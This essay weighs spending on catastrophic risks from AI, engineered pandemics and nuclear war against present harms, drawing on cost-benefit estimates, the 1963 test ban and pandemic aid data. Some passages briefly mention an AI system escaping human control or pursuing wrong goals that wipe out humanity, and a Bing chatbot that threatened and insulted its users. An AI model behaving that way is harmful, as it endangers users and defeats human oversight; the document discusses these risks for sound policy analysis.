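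Shulman and Thornley use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years: a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, 3% of an engineered pandemic and 5% of full-scale nuclear war. Ord reached the AI figure by multiplying a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 by a 20% chance that it would then destroy humanity's long-term potential. If the three dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or 83%. That leaves a 17% chance of at least one, or about 1.85% a decade if the risk is spread evenly. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a world population of under 9 billion. The average American therefore has about a 1% chance of dying in one over the next ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

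They then price a ten-year programme at under $400 billion. Most of the money would go to biological defence, including protective equipment, prototype vaccines and a network that would look for new pathogens in waterways and wastewater. Measures against nuclear war would cost about $10 billion, and AI safety research and governance up to another $10 billion. They assume that the whole programme would lower the ten-year risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in three steps:

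1. A cut of 0.1 points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 lives in expectation among 330 million people.
2. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, the highest rate in official use, that becomes $646 billion.

So the benefits exceed the costs even on assumptions that Shulman and Thornley chose to be unfavourable. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today, and the benefit to them alone, $517 billion, covers the cost. The calculation leaves out foreign lives and smaller disasters, although they argue that the pandemic measures would pay for themselves against outbreaks like COVID-19 alone. Their best guess is that the spending would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points. At that figure, with the central value of a life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are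 over twenty times the costs.

### Testing the probabilities

Under the cautious assumptions, the $400 billion programme breaks even if it lowers the ten-year risk by about 0.062 percentage points, a thirtieth of the 1.85% risk that Shulman and Thornley start from. If the true risk were ten times smaller, the programme would have to remove a third of it to break even, and if it were thirty times smaller, all of it. So the programme could still be worth funding if the starting estimate is moderately too high, but not if it is far too high.

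The starting figure may be too high. It is based on the assumption that every full-scale nuclear war would kill at least 5 billion people, which depends on smoke from burning cities cooling the climate enough to cause a worldwide famine. Some researchers doubt that the cooling would be so severe, and Shulman expects billions of deaths, but fewer than the 5.5 billion estimate behind this assumption. The AI figure has a similar problem, because Ord estimated the chance that AI destroys humanity's long-term potential, and people could permanently lose control of their future without 5 billion of them dying. Leaving AI out reduces the risk to about 0.8% a decade, and the programme would have to remove about 8% of that risk to break even.

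Other forecasts are roughly in line with Ord's figures. Shulman and Thornley cite a report by Joseph Carlsmith that put the existential risk from AI before 2070 above 10%, and a 2022 survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment. They concede that in an earlier survey, small changes in wording shifted researchers' answers by an implausible amount. None of these forecasters could check their answers against past cases, so their agreement is weak evidence.

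The AI part of the programme is easier to justify than the whole. At $10 billion, it breaks even if it lowers the ten-year risk by about one chance in 65,000. Ord's estimate of 10% a century is about 1% a decade, so the money would have to remove only one part in 700 of the risk. Even if his estimate were a hundred times too high, removing 15% of that smaller risk would be enough. It is harder to show that the money would reduce the risk at all. Shulman and Thornley offer no measured effect of AI safety research, and their main argument for the whole programme's 0.1-point reduction is that it is a low bar.

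Timing also matters, and Lazar, Howard and Narayanan argued that extinction from AI was not urgent. Shulman and Thornley spread the risk evenly over the century, but they admit that the most dangerous period for AI may be more than a decade away. They reply that people will probably be better prepared by then, which partly offsets the delay. That is a reasonable guess, but it assumes that somebody will fund the preparation.

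A programme can also pass a cost-benefit test without being the best use of the money. Before discounting, spending $400 billion to save 181,500 American lives works out at $2.2 million a life, well below the $7 million that the test allows. Counting everyone in the world, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million lives in expectation, at $80,000 each. Gates estimated that vaccines save a life for under $5,000. To match that, the whole programme would have to prevent 80 million expected deaths, which means removing 1.6 of the 1.85 percentage points of risk. The AI part alone would have to remove about 4% of the AI risk, which is at least conceivable. Shulman and Thornley therefore have a strong case for choosing the programme over many domestic safety rules that cost more per life saved, but a much weaker case for choosing it over vaccines for poor countries.

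Shulman and Thornley expect cost-benefit analysis to achieve nearly as much as a policy devoted to the far future, because the cheapest measures provide most of the benefit. Suppose a pathogen has a 10% chance of spreading widely and then a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, a combined risk of 1%. Halving one of these chances cuts the risk by half a percentage point, but then halving the other cuts it by only another quarter of a point. Refuges in which survivors could rebuild civilisation would still fail a cost-benefit test, since they would save few people alive today. Shulman and Thornley would fund refuges only up to the amount citizens are willing to pay out of concern for future generations. At $5 a year per American, that is $1.65 billion a year.

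### The 2023 statement on extinction

The statement on AI extinction risk that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023 expresses the same view in one sentence. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The sentence contains no probability, budget or list of measures, which helped people with very different estimates of the danger to sign it. That vagueness does little harm when the measures are cheap. A signatory who shares Ord's estimate and another whose estimate is a hundred times lower could both support spending $10 billion on research, provided they think the research would work.

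Expensive measures are harder to justify. Shulman and Thornley give the example of cautious regulation of new technology, which might deny people useful products and cures for diseases. If slowing AI cost Americans $1 trillion over a decade, then on their cautious assumptions it would have to lower the ten-year risk by about 0.15 percentage points to be worth the cost. That is about 15% of the risk that Ord's figure implies. If his figure were ten times too high, even eliminating the risk would not justify the cost to the United States alone, although it might still be worthwhile if several countries shared the cost.

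## The case for policies that serve both aims

Gates compares vaccines with emission cuts, and Shulman and Thornley price a programme against catastrophe on its own. Some measures reduce both chronic harms and tail risks, and a government that finds one may not have to choose between the two aims.

One measure can reduce both a chronic harm and a tail risk when they have the same cause. Nuclear tests in the open air scatter radioactive dust that ends up in people's food, and they also help weapons designers build better bombs, so a government that stops testing reduces both dangers. Sometimes one institution can address both, as when a laboratory that diagnoses measles every week notices a virus that nobody has seen before. The same party can also be responsible for both, as with an AI company whose current products harm people and whose later ones might do far worse.

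### One policy or two

Economists often object that a government with two independent targets generally needs two independent instruments, a principle they usually credit to Jan Tinbergen. A carbon tax cuts emissions and also cleans the air, but the best rate for the climate would be the best rate for air quality only by luck, and a chimney filter may remove the soot for less. A government that uses both can set each at the right level for its own target.

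Tinbergen's rule is about hitting both targets exactly, but a joint measure that misses them can still be good value. Suppose, for illustration, that two camps have $10 million between them and each has a specialist measure that works equally well at any scale.

| Use of the $10 million | Present deaths prevented | Expected deaths from catastrophe prevented |
|---|---|---|
| All on the present-harm measure | 1,000 | 0 |
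| All on the catastrophe measure | 0 | 1,000 |
| Half on each | 500 | 500 |
| All on a joint measure | 600 | 600 |

The joint measure achieves less on each aim than the specialist measure for that aim, but both camps do better with it than with half the money each. It beats a divided budget only if its two results add up to more than 100, with each expressed as a percentage of what the specialist measure achieves with the full sum. Here they add up to 120. A measure that scored 70 and 20 would be worse than a divided budget, because the camps could get the same results separately for $9 million.

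People can apply this test without deciding how an expected death compares with a certain one, so joint measures appeal to those who disagree about that comparison. But a camp that could win the whole budget would still prefer a measure that specialises in its own aim. The catastrophe score is also still hard to measure, so a joint measure is safest when its score on present harm alone is close to 100.

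Two further conditions are political. Legislators have limited time, as Richards and colleagues point out, and one law uses less of it than two. The two harms must also stay linked. If someone finds an easy way to remove only the present harm, people who joined the campaign because of that harm may leave, and those who fear the catastrophe lose their allies, as happened to opponents of nuclear testing.

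### Strontium-90

In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that was more than twice as powerful as its designers expected. The historian Paul Boyer describes in *From Activism to Apathy* (1984) how its fallout caused illness and death among Japanese fishermen 85 miles away. By 1959 strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions with a half-life of 29 years, was showing up in American wheat and milk. The body treats it like calcium, so children who drink contaminated milk store it in their bones and teeth, where it can cause cancer.

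In December 1958 scientists and other residents of St Louis, Missouri, began collecting children's milk teeth to measure the strontium-90 in them. Their survey eventually found about 50 times as much in the teeth of children born in 1963 as in those of children born in 1950. Only results for older children can have reached President Kennedy, because children born in 1963 did not start losing their teeth until about 1969. Popular accounts are therefore wrong to say that the 50-fold finding helped persuade him to sign a test ban.

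Residents elsewhere tested their own food. Toshihiro Higuchi's history *Political Fallout* describes surveys in the United States and Britain that found unusually contaminated wheat and milk and forced officials to admit that their assurances of safety had too little science behind them. The chemist Linus Pauling combined the two aims in a petition for a test ban, arguing that fallout damaged health everywhere and that a ban could be a first step towards disarmament. More than 9,000 scientists in 43 countries signed it, 219 of them Soviet. American support for a ban rose from 20% in 1954 to 63% in 1957.

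The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), the most important of the campaign groups, also campaigned on both health and the arms race. It ran an advertisement showing the paediatrician Benjamin Spock frowning over a small girl, and speakers at its 1960 rally in New York called for an end to the arms race. The left-wing journalist I. F. Stone thought the health scare gave the campaign its strength. He argued in The New York Review of Books in 1970 that general warnings of cataclysm had never worked as well as a menace that turned up "in the baby's milk bottle and in cancer statistics".

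Protest seems to have influenced Kennedy. After the Soviet Union resumed atmospheric tests in 1961, he waited eight months before doing the same, and History News Network's *The Anniversary the Media--and President Bush--Ignored* attributes the delay to the campaigners. Norman Cousins, SANE's co-chair, then carried messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, according to PeaceVoice's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World*. Stone doubted that public opinion would have been enough without the shock of the Cuban missile crisis and Khrushchev's need to spend less on arms.

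### What the treaty ended

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Negotiators had first aimed to ban all tests, but they could not agree on how to detect underground ones, and Soviet leaders thought the proposed inspections too intrusive.

The treaty ended most fallout, although France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. Radioactivity in the air fell substantially, and Higuchi notes that no newly declared nuclear power has tested in the atmosphere since.

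Underground testing continued. Higuchi traces the technique to American opponents of arms control, who developed it to contain fallout without stopping all tests. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed forces, made continued underground testing a condition of their support for the treaty. Kennedy promised them four "safeguards", which Stone reprinted: an "aggressive" underground test programme, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests, and better detection of Soviet violations. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told senators that pushing Soviet tests underground, where the Americans had more experience, would prolong the US lead.

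Stone's numbers do not support his conclusion that the treaty sped up the arms race. The Atomic Energy Commission told him that the United States had carried out 98 tests before the treaty and 210 in the nearly seven years after it. The first figure cannot be complete, because the country carried out 188 tests between 1951 and 1958 alone. Compared with those years, testing rose by a third, from about 24 tests a year to 31, whereas the commission's totals imply a nearly sixfold increase. Boyer writes that the United States carried out more tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before, but a moratorium took up almost three of the earlier years. McNamara did plan to expand the missile force from over 500 to over 1,700 by 1966, but Kennedy's administration had set that goal in 1961, before the treaty.

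Even so, the 1963 treaty did little to slow the arms race. Bernard Feld, an arms-control specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called it an "ecological blessing" but "an arms-control disaster". Weapons designers used underground tests to perfect missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. The main gain was that other signatories found it harder to build a bomb, because underground testing was difficult and expensive. A treaty banning all tests did not open for signature until 1996, and it is still not in force.

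### Whether the treaty weakened the pressure

In 1959, 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. By 1965, 16% did. Boyer argues that concern fell because the test ban treaty gave an appearance of progress and bombs tested out of sight no longer seemed real. Officials also publicised the benefits of nuclear power, strategists offered the reassuring theory that the weapons existed only to deter, and the Vietnam War drew activists away.

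The order of events suggests that Vietnam was not the only cause. The Student Peace Union's conventions had once drawn hundreds of delegates, but the one in spring 1964 drew 25, and the group disbanded. The major American escalation in Vietnam came in February 1965. In January 1964 Eugene Rabinowitch, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, was already writing that Americans had turned to other things, which he attributed to the test ban, the end of the Cuban crisis and signs of better relations with Moscow. These happened at about the same time, so nobody can say how much the test ban contributed. Some of the relief was also reasonable, as Boyer allows, because war had become less likely even though the arsenals kept growing.

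The historian Lawrence Wittner places the collapse later. His chapter *The Nuclear Threat Ignored* (2013) counts about 200,000 antinuclear marchers in thirteen countries in the spring of 1962 and half a million in twenty countries by 1964. If the treaty had satisfied people everywhere, the marches should have shrunk. Wittner blames the politics and culture of the late 1960s for the movement's near disappearance. His evidence is international and Boyer's is mostly American, so each may be right about the places he describes.

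Even *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*, a sympathetic history in Peace Magazine, says that the treaty and better relations between the superpowers convinced many activists that the nuclear crisis was over. It also lists radioactive contamination from nuclear power plants among the causes of the movement's revival in the late 1970s, which fits Stone's view. In the United States, then, removing the fallout probably did weaken pressure to reduce the larger danger of nuclear war. But the fallout had created much of that pressure, and a campaign about war alone might never have won a treaty.

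### Agreement between the AI camps

Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, make the case for serving both aims in AI policy by arguing that present harms and extinction risk have common root causes. Both had helped to prepare the 2023 statement on extinction, and they were answering critics who called it a distraction from present harms. One cause is that nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably do what their makers intend. For example, a health system's algorithm was meant to direct care to the patients who needed it most, but it used past spending as a measure of need. It discriminated against Black patients because less money had been spent on them. Brauner and Chan fear that a much more capable system with the wrong goal could marginalise or even wipe out humanity. The other cause is competition with little accountability, which they think explains why Microsoft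 rushed out a Bing chatbot that threatened and insulted its users.

They propose public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits of AI companies, human control over critical decisions, and more money for research on safety and social effects. These measures would not serve both aims equally. Monitoring the largest uses of computing power would help a government track the most advanced systems. It would have missed the hospital algorithm and the risk profiles that led the Dutch tax authority to wrongly accuse tens of thousands of families of fraud, because neither needed much computing. Audits come closer to serving both aims. Auditors who test for bias and auditors who test whether a system can escape human control both need legal access to a company's systems and a regulator who will act on their findings. A country has to establish these only once, even though the two kinds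 of test take different skills.

The test ban suggests a weakness in the argument from root causes. A hospital can choose a better measure of need, and a company can train a chatbot to be polite, without anyone learning how to make AI systems reliable in general. Such repairs are worth making, but like the move to underground testing, they remove the visible harm and leave the deeper problem in place. If most public support for AI rules comes from harms like these, it could fade as companies fix them. Brauner and Chan accept that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction, but they do not consider what happens to the alliance when one side gets what it wanted.

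In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) propose an approach that does not depend on a common cause. They borrow it from constitutional law, where an "incompletely theorized agreement" is one in which people agree on a measure while keeping their own reasons for it. They recommend such agreements when a dispute is unlikely to be settled soon and action is urgent, and they cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a precedent. For example, limits on tools for surveillance and manipulation could appeal both to people who worry about abuse of citizens today and to people who fear that some future generation could lock in its values forever. Stix and Maas also suggest agreements on military AI, disinformation and the publication of research that others could misuse.

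Policymakers may treat quarrelling experts as rival interest groups, and Stix and Maas support their case for unity partly by contrasting the divided nanotechnology researchers of the early 2000s with the scientists who opposed anti-missile defences and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting them. A few chosen cases cannot prove that unity helps, and the 1972 treaty is also evidence against the need for a joint policy. According to Boyer, the public took little interest in missile defence, so a small group of specialists made progress on a catastrophic danger without a present harm to attract support.

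Stix and Maas concede that such agreements can be brittle, can cut short a debate that might have produced a better policy, and can shrink into vague principles. The 1963 treaty was brittle because its supporters accepted the same text but wanted conflicting things to happen next. Parents wanted clean milk, peace groups wanted a first step towards disarmament, and the Joint Chiefs wanted to stop the Soviet Union from catching up.

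Later disputes about AI show other limits to agreeing on a policy for different reasons. Such agreement is impossible when people disagree about the policy itself, as they do about restricting the open release of AI models. It is also hard when one party distrusts another's motives, as Lazar, Howard and Narayanan distrusted those of the industry leaders who signed the extinction statement. Even so, a strong audit regime would fit the adaptable institutions that the three called for.

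Stix and Maas advise tying any agreement to concrete measures, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. For AI audits, the two camps could write both sets of tests into the same law and fund both from the start, so that neither set depends on the other camp staying interested. The Joint Chiefs took a similar precaution in 1963 by getting their four safeguards on record before the Senate voted, while the peace movement could only hope that further treaties would follow.

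## Does pandemic preparedness take money from routine disease?

Donors record what their health aid is for, which gives us a rare chance to test whether money for a tail risk comes out of money for chronic harm. Between 2019 and 2022, aid for pandemic preparedness rose steeply while aid for basic care fell. This looks like crowding out, in which more funding for one problem causes less funding for another. Since 2025, however, donors have been cutting aid for both.

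### The sums requested

In 2021 an expert panel appointed by the G20 governments called for at least $34 billion a year in extra public money for pandemic prevention, preparedness and response, and promised a return of 300 to one. The following year WHO and the World Bank put the annual need at $31.1 billion. In its second report, in November 2025, the panel asked for $15 billion a year to address regional and global threats. It also asked every country to spend 0.1–0.2% of its GDP on preparedness at home, and rich countries to add 0.5–1.0% of their defence and security budgets. These figures come from *Closing the Deal?* (von Agris, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a critical study of the panel's work by a group at the University of Leeds.

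About $10.5 billion of the 2022 figure would have to be new international money, which OECD's *What we learned from COVID-19* (2025) describes as affordable. That is about as much as the world spends in total on malaria and tuberculosis. Malaria programmes receive about $3.9 billion a year, according to the Leeds group, and tuberculosis programmes received $6.6 billion in 2025, according to UA.News' *Global tuberculosis incidence fell 1.6% in 2025*. Tuberculosis killed about 1.13 million people in 2025, nearly twice as many as malaria.

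Donors have provided only a small part of what the panel wanted, so the full request cannot have taken money from malaria budgets. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank administers to pay for surveillance, laboratories and staff in poorer countries, had awarded $885 million in grants by the time of the Leeds study.

### How economists estimate pandemic losses

The case for these sums rests on expected loss. Fan, Jamison and Summers (2018), in *Pandemic Risk: How Large Are the Expected Losses?*, modelled the chance that an influenza pandemic would exceed each level of severity and estimated an average of 720,000 deaths a year. Adding the value of those lives to lost income gave an expected loss of about $500 billion a year, or 0.6% of global income. Most of that loss came from rare, severe pandemics.

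Marani and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and Frequency of Extreme Novel Epidemics*, instead compiled epidemics from 1600 onwards and measured the intensity of each as deaths per year relative to world population. They fitted their curve to epidemics before 1945, since vaccines and effective treatments may have weakened later ones. The chance of exceeding a given intensity fell very slowly as intensity rose, roughly in proportion to intensity to the power of −0.71. An epidemic ten times as intense is therefore about a fifth as likely, and adds about twice as much to the expected loss. A tail that fat has no finite average until the analyst sets a limit, which is the difficulty Weitzman found with warming. World population provides a limit here, though not a very helpful one.

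Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023) turned this history into money in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*. Their estimate has three parts:

1. Deaths, each valued at $1.3 million, make up the largest part.
2. Lost output comes from a line fitted to five outbreaks, in which a 1% rise in intensity goes with a 0.46% rise in economic loss.
3. Lost schooling rises in proportion to lost output, at the ratio seen during COVID-19.

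The total is $17.8 trillion in present value, or $712 billion a year, which implies a discount rate of 4%. They expect a pandemic as intense as COVID-19 about once every 105 years, while Marani and colleagues estimate once every 129. The $712 billion estimate is the only source the G20 panel gave for its statement that pandemics cost the world more than $700 billion a year on average.

### The Leeds critique

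The Leeds group has published the most detailed criticism of these numbers. Its main project ran from August 2023 to August 2025 with money from the Brownstone Institute, according to the University of Leeds' *Re-Evaluating the Pandemic Preparedness And REsponse agenda*. The institute, which opponents of COVID-19 lockdowns founded in 2021, also supported the January 2026 study. This funding is a reason to check the group's claims carefully, and some hold up better than others.

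The group is persuasive in doubting that outbreaks are becoming more common. The panel wrote that "pandemic risks continue to rise". One study behind this claim counted 72 outbreaks of animal origin, excluding influenza, between 1963 and 2019. Laboratories had no gene sequencing or rapid field tests in the early years of that period, so they would have missed outbreaks that they now detect. The 72 outbreaks killed 17,232 people in 57 years, 15,771 of them through Ebola and the related Marburg virus. But the loss estimates do not depend on a rising risk. Glennerster and colleagues noted that epidemics had been unusually rare in the past 20 years and still arrived at their loss estimate of $712 billion.

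The group's estimate of the present level of risk is weaker. It used data from the half century before COVID-19 to calculate that epidemics and pandemics killed an average of 19,000 people a year, scaled to today's population, and compared this with deaths from malaria and tuberculosis. That period excludes COVID-19, and if Marani and colleagues are right about how often such a pandemic occurs, there was still a 68% chance of none in those fifty years. Adding the 7.5 million COVID-19 deaths reported to WHO and extending the period to 55 years raises the average to about 154,000 a year. Using the Global Burden of Disease study's estimate of over 12.5 million deaths instead raises it to about 245,000.

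The table uses Glennerster and colleagues' value of $1.3 million per death and leaves out economic losses. The last column gives the share of those deaths that a $31.1 billion programme would have to prevent each year to cover its cost. The highest estimate comes from a 2023 report for the Center for Global Development, an American think tank, and covers respiratory pandemics.

| Basis of the estimate | Expected deaths per year | Value of the lives | Share to prevent |
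|---|---|---|---|
| Half century before COVID-19 (Leeds group) | 19,000 | $25 billion | More than 100% |
| The same, with reported COVID-19 deaths | 154,000 | $200 billion | 16% |
| The same, with modelled COVID-19 deaths | 245,000 | $318 billion | 10% |
| Influenza model (Fan and colleagues) | 720,000 | $936 billion | 3% |
| Center for Global Development report | 2.5 million | $3.3 trillion | 1% |

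On the Leeds figure, the programme cannot pay for itself even if it works perfectly, though it could on any of the other estimates. The Leeds group fairly objects that the highest estimate depends on catastrophes from before modern antibiotics, including medieval plague. Many of those who died in the 1918 influenza pandemic had secondary bacterial infections that doctors can now treat. Nobody knows how much modern medicine has reduced the risk of extreme death tolls, because no pandemic as severe as that of 1918 has tested it.

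The Leeds group also objects to treating the whole economic cost of COVID-19 as a cost of the virus. In the figures Glennerster and colleagues used, output fell by 14.4% in that pandemic and by 6% in the much deadlier one of 1918. The group attributes the difference to lockdowns, but concedes that their effects are hard to separate from those of the virus, since countries with few restrictions suffered too. But governments imposed lockdowns partly because they had no vaccine and too few tests, so if preparation lets them avoid a lockdown next time, the savings are a benefit of preparing. That argument requires evidence that the preparations would work quickly enough, and the Leeds group thinks the panel did not supply it.

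A third objection is that Glennerster and colleagues gave every death the same value, although most people who died of COVID-19 in Britain were over 80. Counting years of life instead would reduce the estimated cost of another COVID-19 much more than that of a repeat of the 1918 flu, which killed many young adults.

The critique is weakest on vaccines. The group notes that the first trials of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines showed no reduction in deaths from all causes. But each trial recorded only about 30 deaths, far too few to detect a reduction, and later large studies found much lower COVID-19 death rates among vaccinated people.

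Even if the group is wrong about the risk, it has a good point about opportunity cost. Gates gives $5,000 as an upper figure for the cost of saving a life with vaccines. To match that, a preparedness programme costing $31.1 billion a year would have to prevent 6.2 million deaths a year, more than twice the highest estimate of deaths from all pandemics. Routine programmes could not spend that much and still save a life for every $5,000, and preparedness would also prevent economic losses. But the next few billion dollars of aid would save more lives if spent on routine disease.

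### Whether aid for routine disease fell

The main evidence of crowding out comes from *Smart spending to combat global health threats*, an OECD working paper by Caroline Penn and colleagues. Chalkidou (2025), a WHO official, lists its findings under the question of whether preparedness is crowding out health systems in *Multilateral Financing for Pandemic Preparedness*, a set of slides for an Asian Development Bank symposium. After 2019, aid for preparedness grew by an average of 32.3% a year, while aid for basic and primary care fell by about 15%, or more than $1 billion. Chalkidou gives the 15% as a yearly rate. The Leeds group gives it as the total fall since 2019, which fits better with a loss of $1 billion. Aid for water and sanitation fell by about $500 million, and aid for family planning and reproductive health also fell.

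The timing is suggestive but isn't proof, for three reasons. Chalkidou warns that donors may have relabelled existing projects as preparedness. The figures also overlap with spending on vaccines and primary care, and they include COVID-19 money. Much of what donors gave in 2021 paid for vaccines and protective equipment for people in danger at the time. That was a response to a current catastrophe, so it is weak evidence of what donors do in quiet years.

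Health aid to poorer countries rose to a record $80.3 billion in 2021, according to figures from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre in Seattle, reported by Euronews (2025). Some routine programmes still lost money. ONE Data's *The troubling hidden trend in health aid* concludes that donors "reshuffled budgets" to pay for the pandemic. Excluding COVID-19 money, health aid in 2023 was still below its pre-pandemic level in the United States, Britain, Germany, Canada and France. If donors had only borrowed from routine care, they should have returned the money as the emergency passed, but by 2023 several of the largest had not.

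The next fall was much larger and had another cause. IHME first estimated that health aid fell 21% in 2025 and that American aid fell 67% (Think Global Health, 2025). Its newer figures, in Think Global Health's *The State of Global Health Funding* (2026), show total health aid falling 12% in 2025 and a further 5% in 2026, leaving it about 16% below its 2024 level. The same article puts the American cut in 2026 at $668 million, or 8%, so the United States must have spent about $8.4 billion in 2025, roughly twice what the first estimate implied. Britain made the largest cut in 2026, of $891 million or 37%, while the Gates Foundation and Japan gave slightly more.

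HIV programmes in poorer countries depended heavily on American money. Donor governments gave them $6.2 billion in 2025, down from $8.3 billion the year before, according to KFF's *Donor Government Funding for HIV in Low- and Middle-Income Countries in 2025*. American payments fell by $2.1 billion, which accounts for the entire drop. KFF attributes this to the US administration's changes to foreign assistance.

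Malaria and tuberculosis lost money in the same way. OECD's *Latest 2026 ODA projections reveal aid for health is further at risk* (2026) projects that aid given directly by governments for tuberculosis control will fall by 57% between 2024 and 2026, and aid for malaria by a similar percentage. These percentages are larger than IHME's partly because IHME also counts foundations and development banks. The Global Fund, which finances programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, has cut country allocations for 2026–2028 by an average of 18%. allAfrica's *Climate Change and Funding Cuts Threaten Malaria Targets* reports that malaria programmes in southern Africa had already scaled back bed nets and preventive drugs.

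Preparedness received none of this money, and it depends on the same donors. According to the OECD, outside sources pay for almost 80% of pandemic prevention, preparedness and response in low-income countries. Health aid is projected to fall by 46.6% in the Democratic Republic of Congo and by 53.5% in Uganda, the two countries that had active Ebola outbreaks when the OECD published its figures.

Emergency money for Ebola arrived only once people were dying. Zawya's *Spending cuts by G7 test the viability of cooperation* (2026) reports that the United States sent $370 million in health and humanitarian support to the region and committed another $500 million to the Ebola response, while the European Union pledged €493 million. Donors who cut routine aid and then pay for an emergency may treat these as separate decisions, but a health ministry in Kinshasa has to deal with the effects of both.

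Some governments have filled part of the gap. Tribune Online's *10.6 million people develop TB, 1.1 million die globally in 2025* (2026) reports that domestic spending on tuberculosis rose 14% in 2025 to $5.6 billion. Donors provided about $1 billion. Low-income countries raised government health spending per person by an average of 8% a year between 2024 and 2026, but total health spending per person still fell by 3% a year.

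Crowding out is most likely inside these national budgets. Chalkidou estimates that preparedness accounts for about $5 per person a year, or 3%, of what good universal health care would cost, and needs another $5. In the poorest countries, however, preparedness could take 60% of current domestic public spending on health. The Pandemic Fund asks countries to contribute alongside its grants, and Chalkidou reports that they and other investors have put in more than seven dollars for each of the fund's. She calls this a success but adds that the money can be counted as additional only if someone shows that countries would not have spent it anyway. The Leeds group worries instead that ministries take their share from more pressing work. The co-financing figure is consistent with both accounts. Chalkidou wants finance ministries to give the health sector exceptional funds for preparedness, so that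 maternal care does not have to compete with it. The G20 panel's idea of drawing on defence budgets would serve the same purpose if defence ministers agreed.

### Laboratories and clinics that serve both

Pandemic preparedness competes less with routine programmes when both use the same equipment. Chalkidou's example is the Xpert machine, which finds tuberculosis by detecting the bacterium's genes. It takes a different cartridge for each disease, so a clinic that uses it daily for tuberculosis can also test for Ebola or COVID-19. She gives a return of up to $20 per dollar for tuberculosis testing where HIV is common, against up to $2 for shared disease surveillance, but marks the figures as unconfirmed. If they are anywhere near right, the tuberculosis benefit alone would justify the machine, which would make it the safest kind of joint measure.

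Tuberculosis programmes could use many more such machines. Of the 10.6 million people who developed tuberculosis in 2025, 2.2 million went undiagnosed or unreported, and only 59% of newly diagnosed patients had a WHO-recommended rapid test.

In *Global Fund Contributions to Health Security in Ten Countries, 2014–20*, Boyce and colleagues (2021) compared each line of the Global Fund's budgets with the capacities that countries need to detect and handle emergencies. They found that more than a third of the money supported such capacities. Routine disease control and preparedness therefore share budget lines, but this does not show that a laboratory paid for by a malaria grant will recognise a new virus. An outbreak could also overwhelm staff whom the routine programme needs.

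Routine vaccination is a form of preparedness against known diseases. Africanews reports that 59 countries had large or disruptive measles outbreaks in 2025, including 11 that had previously eliminated the disease. In low-income countries, only 57% of children received a second dose of measles vaccine. A donor who moved money from those vaccinations to surveillance for unknown viruses would make measles outbreaks more likely.

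The Leeds group accepts that stronger primary care makes populations more resilient, but objects that current programmes concentrate on surveillance, tests and vaccines. This objection applies more to a vaccine factory that stands idle between pandemics than to a shared laboratory. The panel also wants such factories. They do little for malaria patients, so they have to be judged solely as spending on tail risk, but they may still be worth having if they bring vaccines forward by several months.

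### Deaths from routine disease during Ebola

An outbreak can also take resources from routine care. The best-documented case is the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16, which killed about 11,300 people, mostly in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. Clinics closed, health workers died, and patients stayed away for fear of infection.

*Effects of Response to 2014–2015 Ebola Outbreak on Deaths from Malaria, HIV/AIDS, and Tuberculosis, West Africa* (Parpia and colleagues, 2016) models the effect of halving access to care. It estimates 6,269 extra deaths from the three diseases in Guinea, 2,819 in Sierra Leone and 1,535 in Liberia. The total of about 10,600 is nearly as large as the death toll from Ebola. The uncertainty is wide, with a range for Guinea of about 2,600 to 12,400, and the result depends on the assumption that access fell by half.

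A separate study of Sierra Leone estimated, on its most conservative assumptions, that there were 3,600 extra maternal and newborn deaths and stillbirths in 2014–15, compared with just under 4,000 Ebola deaths in the country. Estimates that count only deaths from the new pathogen therefore miss perhaps half the harm when health systems are weak. This strengthens the case for stopping outbreaks early, and equally the case for funding clinics that can stay open during them, with protective equipment for staff and a way to separate infectious patients.

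The response to a pandemic can do similar damage. The Leeds group argues that lockdowns in poor countries were ineffective and badly harmed health and livelihoods. It also cites an IHME estimate that payments on COVID-19 loans alone have reduced health budgets in low- and middle-income countries by 8.9% a year. On that evidence, a government that prepares badly for a pandemic may have less to spend on routine care long after the pandemic ends.

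### The false alarm of 1976

Preparedness also takes money and can harm people when the catastrophe does not come. In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of a strain of swine influenza that scientists feared was related to the virus of 1918. President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American, and Congress voted $135 million for it. Vaccinations began in October. The virus never spread beyond the base, but doctors began to report cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, among vaccinated people. The government stopped the campaign in December, after about 45 million people had received the vaccine. Later studies put the added risk at roughly one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 cases, and around 30 people died.

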